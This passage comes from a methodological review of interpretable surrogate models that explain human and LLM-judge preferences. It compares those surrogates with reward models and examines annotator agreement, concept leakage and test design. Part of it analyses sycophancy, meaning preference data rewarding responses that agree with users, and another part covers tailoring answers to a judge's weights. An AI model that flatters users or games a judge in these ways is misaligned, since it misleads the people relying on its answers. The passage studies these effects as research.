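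The surrogate is again a logistic regression, in this case a Bayesian one. It starts by assuming that every weight is close to zero and moves a weight away only as far as the data justify. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it predicted 71.3% of people's choices. Sharma and colleagues call this comparable to the roughly 72% that a 52-billion-parameter reward model got after training on the same data.

If that is right, 24 readable features capture nearly everything that a very large black-box model could learn from this dataset. This result is better evidence for surrogates than the contest on forum votes, because the responses come from an AI assistant and people compared them directly. The presence or absence of any single feature changes a response's probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points.

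But the researchers took the 72% from an earlier paper by Anthropic staff instead of running the two models side by side, so the models may have faced different test pairs. An accuracy near 71% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the surrogate's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 74%. The researchers also appear to have used the held-out pairs to choose how strongly to pull the surrogate's weights towards zero, but choosing that one setting can't have inflated the result by much.

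A more serious omission is that Sharma and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 would have picked the winner if asked directly. GPT-4 supplied every feature score, and several features, including "informative", "relevant" and "well written", are close to a judgment of which response is better. If GPT-4 also picked the winner about 71% of the time, the surrogate would mainly be reproducing GPT-4's opinion, and the features would describe that opinion.

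### Other comparisons and what they measure

Several other researchers have compared readable models with black boxes, and most found that the readable models performed no worse. But much of this evidence comes from tasks other than predicting human choices.

| Readable model | Rival | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues, 14 features scored by Flan-T5 | Reward model on the same base and data | Claude 2's verdict on the response each model picks, HH-RLHF | 74.2% against 58.8% |
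| Go and colleagues, same design | Same | Same, forum data | 58.0% against 56.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SARM | Skywork reward model; GPT-4.1 | RewardBench 2 score | 73.6 against 71.8 and 72.3 |
| Oprea and Bâra, text model plus four features | Same text model without the features | Accuracy on human choices, HH-RLHF | 83% against 72% |

Go and colleagues' comparison is the fairest in one respect, because they trained the surrogate and an ordinary reward model on the same preference data, with Flan-T5-XL as the underlying LLM in both. Each model scored 16 generated responses, and Claude 2 compared the top-scoring one with a response drawn at random from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the surrogate's win rate was 15.4 points higher than the reward model's, a gap more than three times its standard error. On the forum data, the gap was 1.6 points with a standard error of nearly 6, so there is no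 sign of a difference.

These figures measure how often Claude 2 prefers a response. A surrogate built from one LLM's ratings of helpfulness and detail may well select responses that another LLM rates highly. Because of this risk, Go and colleagues avoided using GPT-3.5 as the judge, since it had scored features for one of their surrogates. They list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. The experiment is good evidence that the surrogate is useful for choosing responses, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate or the reward model better predicts what people chose.

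SARM, the reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside it, scored higher overall than GPT-4.1 on RewardBench 2, but its lead comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, "Focus", where SARM scored 96.0 and GPT-4.1 scored 73.4. Across the other five, SARM averaged 69.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 72.1. One of those five is factuality, where SARM scored 68.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9. Two smaller SARM models scored only 62.5 and 64.2 overall.

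As a useful control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a layer of the same size that started from random values, and the overall score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The readable features therefore helped the reward model, at least on this benchmark. But a sparse autoencoder's features are very different from a short list of named reasons, so this result doesn't show whether a short list would also have been enough.

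*SparseRM* compares its reward model with four black-box reward models trained on the same small sets of labels, about 1,000 per task. With Gemma 2 9B as the base, its model was the most accurate on a test of truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety tests. But the truthfulness pairs come from questions with known answers. The scoring part of the model also has 512 hidden units, so no feature has a single readable weight. The results show that a small set of features can carry enough information to predict well, though a readable formula based on those features might do worse.

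Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find how paired responses differ, and they claim that a small number of the resulting features account for most of the predictive signal that black-box models achieve. This is encouraging, but "most" can mean just over half. If a black-box model is 70% accurate, 20 points above chance, a surrogate that is 61% accurate has most of that lead.

#### A result that looks too good

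Oprea and Bâra's result is the most striking and the hardest to believe. They started with a DeBERTa reward model, an encoder of about 435 million parameters, which predicted 72% of the choices in HH-RLHF. Accuracy rose to 83% when they added four simple measurements: response length, a toxicity score, whether the response was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the request's. All ten language models they tested improved by 7 to 11 points.

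The test set has 8,550 pairs, so sampling error is about 0.4 points and can't explain the gain. If the gain is genuine, a small model with four extra numbers beats Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model by 11 points, although the two results may not cover the same parts of the dataset. By the earlier formula for noise ceilings, 83% is possible only if two people would agree on at least 72% of these pairs. Annotators in He et al. agreed on only 53% to 60% of conversations from this dataset, partly because they could also choose to stay neutral.

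Adding length alone raised accuracy from 72% to 75%, which is especially odd because the model already had the whole response as input and Oprea and Bâra found that winning responses were on average only 16 characters longer than losing ones. They suggest that the features matter through their interactions with the text. This is possible, but a leak of information from the test set would also produce gains like these. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

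We would learn little about surrogates even from a successful replication. Oprea and Bâra tested the text model alone and with four features added, but they give no result for the features on their own, and most of what the combined model has learned is in a black box.

### Judges and reward models since 2024

The judges in the eight-domain contest are now outdated. In Zhang and colleagues' table, GPT-4o scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and GPT-4.1, released the following year, scored 72.3. Such gains don't show that current models are also better at predicting what ordinary people choose, because many benchmark items have a correct answer, unlike many human choices.

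The best recent evidence comes from Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*. They tested 50 open-weight judges, meaning LLMs whose parameters anyone can download, on eight sets of labelled comparisons. They also trained a probe for each judge. A probe is a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations and learns from human labels which response people prefer, while the judge itself stays unchanged. These are the averages over the 50 judges on the four sets closest to ordinary preference judgements:

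| Source of the human choices | Judge's verdict | Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| PKU | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |

Except on MT-Bench, these numbers are no higher than those from 2024, possibly because the average includes weak judges. The models in the study range from 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters and do not include the leading commercial models. The best current judges very probably do better, but the table is a reason not to assume that a newer LLM can predict what people will pick.

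In the HH-RLHF row, the average judge gets 58.2%, and training a probe on human labels doesn't help, whereas Sharma and colleagues' surrogate got 71.3%. The two studies used different samples, and Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of the dataset. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate would beat the judges in a direct comparison, but it is a good reason to run one. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't include a concept surrogate, so their results don't show how one would compare with these judges.

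Their study also casts some doubt on RewardBench 2 for comparing models. They measured how well response length alone predicts the label in each of eight datasets. RewardBench 2 had the highest score, 0.96, while HH-RLHF had 0.49 and PKU 0.51. A model can do very well on a benchmark like that by favoring responses of the right length. SARM may not have gained its score that way, but a comparison on RewardBench 2 should include a baseline that uses only length.

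Newer LLMs could improve surrogates as well as the models they are compared with. Go and colleagues varied the size of the LLM that scored their features from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and the surrogate's picks won steadily more often as the scorer grew. A surrogate with concept scores from a 2026 model might well beat the 2024 version, so a fair comparison would use surrogates and judges built on LLMs of similar age.

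### What a fair comparison needs

People run these contests to answer two different questions, and each needs a different kind of fairness.

A test of whether readability reduces accuracy should give every method the same labelled pairs for training and the same budget for LLM calls. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave the methods they compared the same labelled pairs and accounted for computation separately. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate costs more per prediction than a judge without examples. Their LLM handles up to 20 concepts in a call and repeats each call with the responses swapped, so a pair with 60 relevant concepts would need six calls, plus one to select the concepts. Their choice of the eight-vote judge as a rival of roughly similar cost is reasonable, although that judge ran on a smaller and cheaper LLM than the one that scored the concepts.

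The comparison also depends on the amount of training data. A surrogate with a few dozen non-zero weights can learn them from 2,800 pairs, while a fine-tuned LLM may need far more to reach its best accuracy. HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 training pairs, so repeating the comparison with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of them would show whether the black-box models overtake the surrogate, and at roughly how many pairs.

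To check whether a surrogate's explanation has left something out, researchers should compare the surrogate with the strongest model available, whatever it costs. Even an expensive model with ten times as many labels can predict unseen choices better only by finding a real pattern in them. Both models must be tested on the same pairs, and the stronger model must not have been trained on their labels, which is hard to guarantee when the pairs have been public for years.

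A better way to test whether a rival model captures something the surrogate misses is to fit a small regression on both models' predicted probabilities, rather than compare their accuracies. If the combination predicts new choices better than the surrogate alone, the rival's predictions contain information that the surrogate's lack, even if the two models are equally accurate. The fine-tuned Llama and the comparison surrogate differed by about 10 points on legal advice and 9 points in the other direction on general questions, so combining them might predict choices noticeably better than either does alone. The pairs that the rival gets right and the surrogate gets wrong would then be the obvious place to look for missing concepts.

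The test set has to be large enough to separate the models. If two models disagree on 35% of pairs, detecting a 2-point gap in accuracy at two standard errors takes about 3,500 test pairs, and a 1-point gap takes about 14,000. The comparison should also include the LLM that scores the concepts, given examples and asked to judge the pairs directly, and a rule based on length alone. All of this is affordable on existing public data. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their entire project at about $2,000.

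## Checking surrogates against what people say

A surrogate can predict choices well even if its concept scores don't measure what their names suggest. Researchers can check the scores by having people judge the same responses on the same concepts. They can also ask people why they chose a response and compare the answers with the surrogate's weights. Both checks are hard because people disagree about which response is clearer or more expert and may misreport their own reasons.

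### Do people agree with the concept scores?

For Calderon and colleagues, six people checked Gemini's concept scores. Each person gave 400 answers, saying whether the first response fitted a concept's definition better, the second did, both fitted it equally, or the concept was irrelevant. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27 between pairs of people and 0.33 between Gemini and the majority answer.

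Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their usual mix of answers. If everyone used the four answers equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.27 would mean that two raters agreed 45% of the time. If 60% of all answers were "equal", the same kappa would mean that they agreed around 57% of the time.

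Gemini's 0.33 is its agreement with a majority, while the 0.27 is agreement between individual people, so the difference doesn't show that Gemini scores concepts better than people do. A majority is usually less erratic than an individual, so a seventh person's agreement with it might also have been above 0.27.

How much more a person would agree with the majority than with another person depends on where the disagreement lies. Suppose there were only two answers, equally common, and each person independently had the same chance of being right on every item. A kappa of 0.27 between people would then mean that each was right 76% of the time, and a seventh person would reach a kappa of about 0.42 with the majority. Gemini, at 0.33, would be right about 70% of the time, which is worse than a typical person. If instead everyone agreed on 27% of items and guessed on the rest, a seventh person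 would reach only 0.27 with the majority, and Gemini would be better than a typical person.

The alternative annotator test makes a fairer comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced it to decide whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person and the LLM with everyone else. Suppose three of the other five people say response A is clearer and two say the responses are equal. If the LLM picks A and the person left out picks "equal", the LLM matches more of the group and wins the item. If both pick A, they tie.

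The advantage probability is the share of items on which the LLM wins or ties, averaged over the people left out. Gemini's was 0.85, so the person left out was strictly closer to the group on an average of 15% of items. The LLM passes if a statistical test shows, for at least half of the people, that its share of wins and ties is no more than a margin ε below the person's share of wins and ties. Gemini passed with ε set at 0.1, which allows its share to be up to ten percentage points lower than the person's.

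An LLM can pass this test even if it and all six people choose among the four answers at random. Its advantage probability would still be about 0.72, because ties count in its favour. With 400 independent items, it would usually pass at ε = 0.1, since it would be no worse than the people. The 0.85 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Calderon and colleagues' 400 items are also not fully independent, because they come from only 40 pairs.

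*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test that shares several of its authors, acknowledges this limit. It says that a pass means something only if people share a signal for the LLM to preserve, and it recommends human agreement of at least 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa. Calderon and colleagues' 0.27 is slightly above that minimum.

The new test replaces one human answer per item with the LLM's and measures whether agreement in the group falls. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so an LLM could pass even if agreement fell from 0.27 to about 0.20. LLMs passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. A pass for one LLM on one task is therefore weak evidence about other LLMs or tasks.

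The six annotators were two PhD students and four undergraduates, so Gemini's passing the check is reasonable evidence that it scores concepts about as well as another student would. It doesn't show that the Reddit users who cast the votes would score clarity the same way. The check also can't have covered all 624 concepts. Because it used the comparison method's format, it doesn't directly validate the 1-to-7 ratings.

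Some concepts are also probably harder to score than others, and averages over all the concepts hide this. Suppose a person chooses purely on expertise, expertise has a correlation of 0.6 with confidence, and half the variation in the LLM's expertise scores is random error. If the LLM scores confidence perfectly, the regression will give confidence about two-thirds as much weight as expertise. The noisy score captures only part of expertise's effect, and the regression wrongly attributes some of the rest to confidence because the two are correlated.

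Noise in the LLM's scores could affect Calderon and colleagues' finding that people reward confidence and give accuracy no weight. An LLM can score confidence from the tone of the text, but it needs factual knowledge to score accuracy. If its accuracy scores are much noisier than its confidence scores, people could care about accuracy more than the weights suggest. Separate kappas for accuracy and confidence would show whether this is a serious risk.

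### When a concept score restates the verdict

An LLM's errors in scoring concepts may be systematic. If Gemini would rate response A as better overall, it may also score A slightly higher on clarity, expertise and helpfulness. Several of the concept scores used in the surrogate would then partly reflect Gemini's overall rating.

In the extreme case, the concept scores contain only Gemini's overall verdict and random noise. If each of 21 scores matches the verdict 70% of the time and is otherwise random, a surrogate that weights them equally will recover the verdict on 97% of pairs, because the random parts mostly cancel out. Gemini on its own predicts 64.0% of people's choices, so this surrogate would predict about 63% of them, even though none of its scores would measure the concept it is named after.

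The real surrogate is only 1.5 to 2.0 points more accurate than Gemini, and that difference can only come from pairs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the surrogate is right on roughly 54% to 55% of those. On the other 80%, where they agree, the weights may describe people's reasons, or they may only be an indirect way of getting Gemini's choice between the two responses.

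I doubt that the scores only restate the verdict, because adding domain-specific concepts and weights raised the surrogate's accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 62.3% to 65.5%. If every score were a noisy copy of the verdict, the 75 shared concepts should already have captured nearly all of it. But some scores are clearly more likely than others to restate the verdict, especially the score for "helpfulness", which was one of the top concepts for the LLM judges.

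The effect can be much larger when the same person supplies both the scores and the choices. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a game in which a person and a computer-controlled teammate catch moving targets for points. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five teammates, rated both on eight statements, and then chose the one they preferred. They did this once with few targets and once with many.

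The researchers predicted the choices with a logistic regression on the differences between the two teammates, the same kind of model as a preference surrogate. The model was 62% accurate when its inputs were measurements from the game, such as scores and how often the teammate took a target the player was chasing. When it used the players' own ratings instead, accuracy was 84% with few targets and 81% with many.

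Mayer and colleagues conclude that the ratings capture something that the measurements miss. That is probably true, since no measurement in the game records whether a teammate seemed to understand the player. But the players gave their ratings just before they chose between teammates, and one of the statements they rated was "The bot was fun to play with". A player who rates one teammate as more fun has almost stated which one they will choose, so some of the roughly 20 extra points must come from players expressing that preference in their ratings.

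The less accurate model is arguably the better explanation here. It suggests that players disliked teammates who took their targets, which a designer can act on. The more accurate model suggests that players preferred the more fun teammate when there were many targets on the screen, but a designer would still have to find out what made that teammate fun.

### Detecting and reducing leakage

Researchers have studied a similar problem, called leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then use those predictions to choose a label, such as the species. The label is supposed to depend only on the concepts. Leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries information that doesn't belong to it.

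Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms. In task leakage, a predicted concept Ĉ tells us more about the label *Y* than the true concept *C* does:

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In inter-concept leakage, the prediction for one concept contains more information about a second concept than the true values of the first do. For a preference surrogate, Ĉ could be Gemini's clarity score, *C* the score that people would give, and *Y* the response that won.

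*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts an experiment with handwritten digits that shows how leakage can happen. The task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even, but the model has concepts for only two of the ten digits. For any other digit, both true concept labels are "no", whether the digit is odd or even. But the first part of the model outputs probabilities, which can differ slightly between, say, an 8 and a 9. The second part can learn to use those differences to predict whether the digit is odd.

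Finer scores allow more leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that yes-or-no predictions also leak, but less. By that logic, Calderon and colleagues' ratings from 1 to 7 could leak more than their three-valued comparisons. The two methods' overall accuracies differ by only half a point, so there is no sign of a large average difference.

The analogy with preference surrogates is limited because Gemini is not trained on the human choices before it scores the concepts. In many bottleneck models, training rewards the concept predictor for getting the final label right, which favors encoding the label in the concept scores. Gemini's scores mainly leak its own overall judgment, so leakage alone should not make a surrogate much more accurate than Gemini is by itself.

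Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts that should be least useful, those whose true values correlate most weakly with the label. It trains a simple classifier on the predicted values of the weakest concept, then the weakest two, and so on, and compares each classifier with one trained on the true values. If the predicted values of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label much better than the true ones, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define a separate score for each of the two forms of leakage.

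This comparison would require human concept scores for a preference surrogate. Researchers could fit one regression to the LLM's scores and another to people's, and see which predicts the choices better. If the LLM's scores predict better on concepts that hardly matter to people, its overall judgment of the responses has probably influenced its concept scores. Calderon and colleagues' 40 pairs are far too few for this test.

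Some ways to limit leakage in bottleneck models carry over fairly directly to surrogates. One is to train the model's two parts independently, so that the second learns from true concept labels. For a surrogate, this would mean learning the weights from human concept scores, which is expensive. It's cheaper to have the LLM score each concept in a separate call, as Sharma and colleagues did with GPT-4. They also reminded GPT-4 in the prompts that the two responses might be equal on the feature.

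Another easy check is to add Gemini's overall verdict to the regression as a separate input. If the weight on clarity then drops sharply, clarity was probably a proxy for the verdict. But the test can understate the importance of clarity, since Gemini may have preferred the response because it was clearer, so a weight that remains is more informative than one that disappears.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to treat all leakage as harmful. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and its concepts don't include "scales", a strict bottleneck will force it to make mistakes. In a test on bird species, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. A model can leak and still respond properly when an expert corrects one of its concepts, if its training included such corrections.

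That is a good argument for someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them. It helps much less if the weights are the whole point. When the list lacks a real reason, a leak-free surrogate will often predict worse, and researchers can take that as a warning. A leaky one will predict better and give the credit to whichever concepts the leak came through. (Espinosa Zarlenga points out, fairly, that a leak-free model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either.)

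Explaining an image classifier's output with a statement such as "This is a bathroom because it has a toilet" assumes that toilets are easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they explained. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

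The same may be true of preferences. If the two options are equally common, Gemini's 64.0% accuracy on human choices corresponds to a kappa of 0.28, close to the 0.33 for its agreement with people on individual concepts. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and different numbers of options. Still, it gives no reason to think that Gemini recognises clarity or expertise much more reliably than it guesses which response people will prefer.

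People also find long lists of concepts harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. Most participants wanted lists of no more than 32 concepts.

### Agreeing with users who are right

Even a well-measured concept can mislead if its definition combines two things that people treat differently. The best-known finding from a preference surrogate has this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, with other features held equal, and they took this as evidence that human feedback encourages sycophancy. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

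The researchers checked the finding by refitting the surrogate six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and by removing other features. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone ranked higher in some versions.

The weak point is the definition of agreement. GPT-4 labeled which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" the user had stated, and a second feature covered those the user had implied. Neither feature accounts for whether the user was right, so a response that accepts a false claim about vaccines and one that confirms a correct sum both count as agreeing. The surrogate then gives agreement the same weight in all cases.

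The separate feature for truthfulness should account for some of this, but only as far as GPT-4's truthfulness scores are accurate. If they are noisy, some of the effect of truthfulness will be attributed to agreement with correct users. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2. They argue that labelling errors are not a significant issue in such a large dataset. A large dataset makes the weights more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that noisy scores cause.

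In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human preferences with the missing distinction, using three datasets, HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries). An LLM labelled the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable.

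| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Gaps in percentage points.*

On HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, people prefer agreement overall. But that preference is about 15 points when the user's claim is valid and only 3 points when it is an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Much of the effect of matching the user's beliefs in the surrogate model may therefore reflect a preference for responses that agree with users who are right, which few people would call sycophancy.

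Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Arena, where the largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid claims. They report only groups with more than 100 comparisons, and a group near that minimum would have a standard error of around 7 points, so the gap's exact size may be unreliable. But it is too large to ignore, and it comes from real users voting on chatbots.

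The datasets also differ in the effect of stakes. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 on HH-RLHF. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF judged responses as if they had written the requests, while Arena's users voted on real conversations. A single weight for agreement, fitted to both datasets, would not describe either one accurately.

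The reanalysis has weaknesses too. It compares agreeableness without controlling for length, quality or anything else, which Sharma and colleagues' regression at least tries to do. It also relies on an LLM to decide which claims are valid. The LLM matched the majority label from three of the authors on 92% of 299 examples, but those authors had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so people labeling independently would probably agree with it less. Two other LLM graders gave results in the same direction.

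A simple improvement would be to combine the two designs. A surrogate could have one concept for agreeing with a valid claim and another for agreeing with an invalid one, alongside the other features. If people reward only the first, the weights would show it.

To test the harmful case directly, Sharma and colleagues also wrote requests based on 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between a response that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. People tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so the test shows how easily a persuasive falsehood can fool people, not how much they enjoy hearing that they are right.

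### Weights and stated reasons

So far, people have checked the inputs. They could also help check the output by giving their own reasons, which researchers can compare with the surrogate's weights. If the reasons and weights differ, either could be wrong.

Interviews give some reason to doubt the weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical patients and explained their decisions. These comparisons closely resemble preference judgements, and researchers often model them with the same kind of weighted sum.

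Ten of the 20 people described thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as counting a feature only beyond a certain point. Some ignored most features to make a decision easier, or gave each patient points for favourable ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that linear models with stable weights do not capture these ways of deciding. With only 20 people, the true share who describe non-linear rules could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, but even 30% would be a problem for a model that assumes nobody uses them.

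A linear surrogate can miss such a rule and still predict very well. Suppose a person picks the clearer response unless exactly one of the two contains a serious error, in which case she picks the one without it. If exactly one response contains a serious error in 10% of pairs, and errors are unrelated to clarity, a surrogate that always follows clarity will predict 95% of her choices. She would correctly say that she never accepts a serious error when she can avoid it.

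Neither of Calderon and colleagues' scoring methods would capture her rule well. The comparison method records only which response is more accurate, so a dangerous dose of medicine and a slightly wrong date can get the same score. The rating method subtracts one rating from the other, so accuracy ratings of 7 and 5 give the same difference as 4 and 2, even if only the response rated 2 contains a serious error. Adding "contains a serious error" as a separate concept would fix this case without making the surrogate harder to read. But researchers have to know about the rule first, and interviews are a good way to learn about it.

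People's accounts are not fully reliable either. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interviews, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Keswani and colleagues plausibly see the changes as part of a learning process, but this means that explaining a decision can alter it. Someone who has spent half an hour reflecting on kidney allocation may describe a rule that would not have guided a quick choice. People who vote on chatbot responses probably reflect much less, so their rules could be cruder than those the participants described.

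Another limit of surveys is that people can report only what the researchers ask about. The survey in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* did not ask about length, so it could not reveal that length was important.

Players in Mayer and colleagues' game also wrote down why they chose a teammate, so their explanations can be compared directly with the regression. Most of the explanations were about teamwork. One player praised a teammate for getting out of the way when the player had picked a target. This comment matches the regression results, which gave very strong evidence that players disliked teammates who took their targets when targets were scarce.

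In the regression, players also preferred teammates whose scores were close to their own, which Mayer and colleagues interpret as an aversion to inequality. None of the example explanations they print from players mentions equal scores. Players may not have realised that equal scores mattered to them. But the least popular teammate, chosen only 20% to 23% of the time, both ignored what the player was doing and scored the most points. Players may have avoided it because of how it behaved rather than because of the score gap, in which case their own account would be the better explanation.

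To test such disagreements, researchers can write down a person's stated rule, fit a surrogate to that person's earlier choices, and compare how well each predicts the person's later choices. If the rule predicts better, the surrogate has missed something the person knew. If the surrogate predicts better, the person may have misreported the rule, changed their mind or applied it inconsistently. Showing the person some of the earlier pairs again would help distinguish these explanations.

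Checking a surrogate against a person's stated reasons requires many choices from that person, which public datasets of votes do not provide. A surrogate fitted to thousands of anonymous voters averages over their rules. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, its weight on length could be close to zero even if every voter who gave length as a reason was telling the truth.

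## Experiments that test whether the explanation is right

When a surrogate's weights disagree with what people say about their own choices, researchers often can't tell from the choices alone which account is right. Two kinds of experiment can help. Researchers can make up a set of reasons, generate choices from them, and check whether a surrogate recovers those reasons. They can also change a response in a way that should alter the target's choice if the explanation is right, and check whether it does.

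### Planting the reasons

Findeis and colleagues ran the first kind of test on inverse constitutional AI, the method that explains choices with a list of written principles. They made three datasets of 30 comparisons, ten for each of three rules. The first dataset used arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the second, the rules were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, as most people and LLMs do. The third reversed the choices in the second, so that false, useless and rude answers won.

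GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the choices in the first and third datasets notably better with the recovered principles than without them. On the second dataset, its agreement with the choices was high either way, though more variable when it had the principles. Findeis and colleagues report that the recovered principles often closely match the planted ones. The ice-cream dataset is the most convincing, because an LLM has no consistent preference between lemon and raspberry and can only match the choices by following the principles.

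This test was easy because each comparison came from a single rule, whereas real responses differ in many ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo handled the reversed rules in this test but did no better than chance on real data, when given the reversed AlpacaEval choices described earlier. Anthropic's Claude models were better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at following a constitution written for those choices, so part of the failure was in applying the principles rather than finding them.

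Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, set a harder test with simulated aircraft. They trained decision trees on choices between pairs of flights, using a known formula instead of a person to generate the choices. Each tree scores each moment of a flight through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50. In one task, a jet has to follow another that turns at random. The formula for this task uses four features of the flight. It heavily penalises altitudes below 50 and sets the ideal distance between the jets at 20.

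The best of ten trees used all four features in the formula and found the altitude threshold. It missed the ideal distance, because the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used features that the formula doesn't contain, such as how fast the gap between the jets was changing. Someone who read the tree as a list of reasons would think that the formula depended on this speed and would not learn the ideal distance.

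The tree's overall performance did not reveal this. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with the formula's, and a jet that used the tree to choose its actions scored slightly better on the formula than one that used the formula directly. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few of the comparisons depended on getting the distance exactly right. They also chose which tree to examine by comparing all ten with the formula, which researchers can't do when the target is a group of people.

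The trees' performance held up until about 20% of the simulated choices were wrong, and it barely fell with only a quarter of the usual data. This is encouraging because human choices are noisy. But these checks measured how well the jets flew and how well the trees ranked flights, so they don't show whether trees trained on noisier choices still used the right features.

A simpler example shows how a surrogate can miss half of a rule. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) used a standard exercise in which a cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on it. Each step earns a point only if the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. They generated 200-step runs of random movements, and the run with more points won each comparison. They then fitted a small differentiable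 decision tree, which gives each case a probability of going down each branch instead of a yes-or-no answer, so it can learn the same way a neural network does.

The tree learned that the pole should stay upright, but it had no clear rule about the cart's position. The data came from random movements, which usually make the pole fall long before the cart gets near the end of the track, and after the fall the cart's position doesn't affect the points. The tree could therefore predict the choices well without a rule about position. A system trained on the tree balanced the pole about as well as one trained on a neural network, as long as the cart started near the centre.

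The same thing could happen with chatbot responses. If nearly all the dangerous answers in a dataset were also badly written, a surrogate could use poor clarity to predict that people would reject them, and give safety no weight. It would predict the preferences in that dataset well but fail on a dangerous answer written clearly.

Researchers could test the surrogate of Calderon and colleagues by checking whether it recovers weights they chose themselves. They could keep Gemini's real concept scores for the 3,200 comparisons, invent a set of weights, then repeatedly generate choices with the logistic formula and refit the regression. If they gave accuracy a substantial weight and the regression often estimated it as zero, the zero weight found for real people would be little evidence that they ignore accuracy. The test needs no new human judgements or LLM calls, and because it uses the real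 scores, it includes the overlap between concepts that the ice-cream test left out.

However, it would not test the scores themselves, because choices generated from Gemini's accuracy scores will be easy to explain with those scores even if the scores are poor.

### Writing answers to suit a judge

Calderon and colleagues instead tested their explanations by acting on them. If a surrogate is right that a judge rewards expertise, answers written to show expertise should win more often.

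Two LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered the same 50 new requests from each of the eight domains in three ways. The first answer was plain. For the second, the prompt asked the LLM to consider the four concepts with the largest weights in the judge's explanation for that domain. For the third, the prompt named four randomly chosen domain-specific concepts. The judge then compared the second and third answers with the plain one. The win rate counts a tie as half a win.

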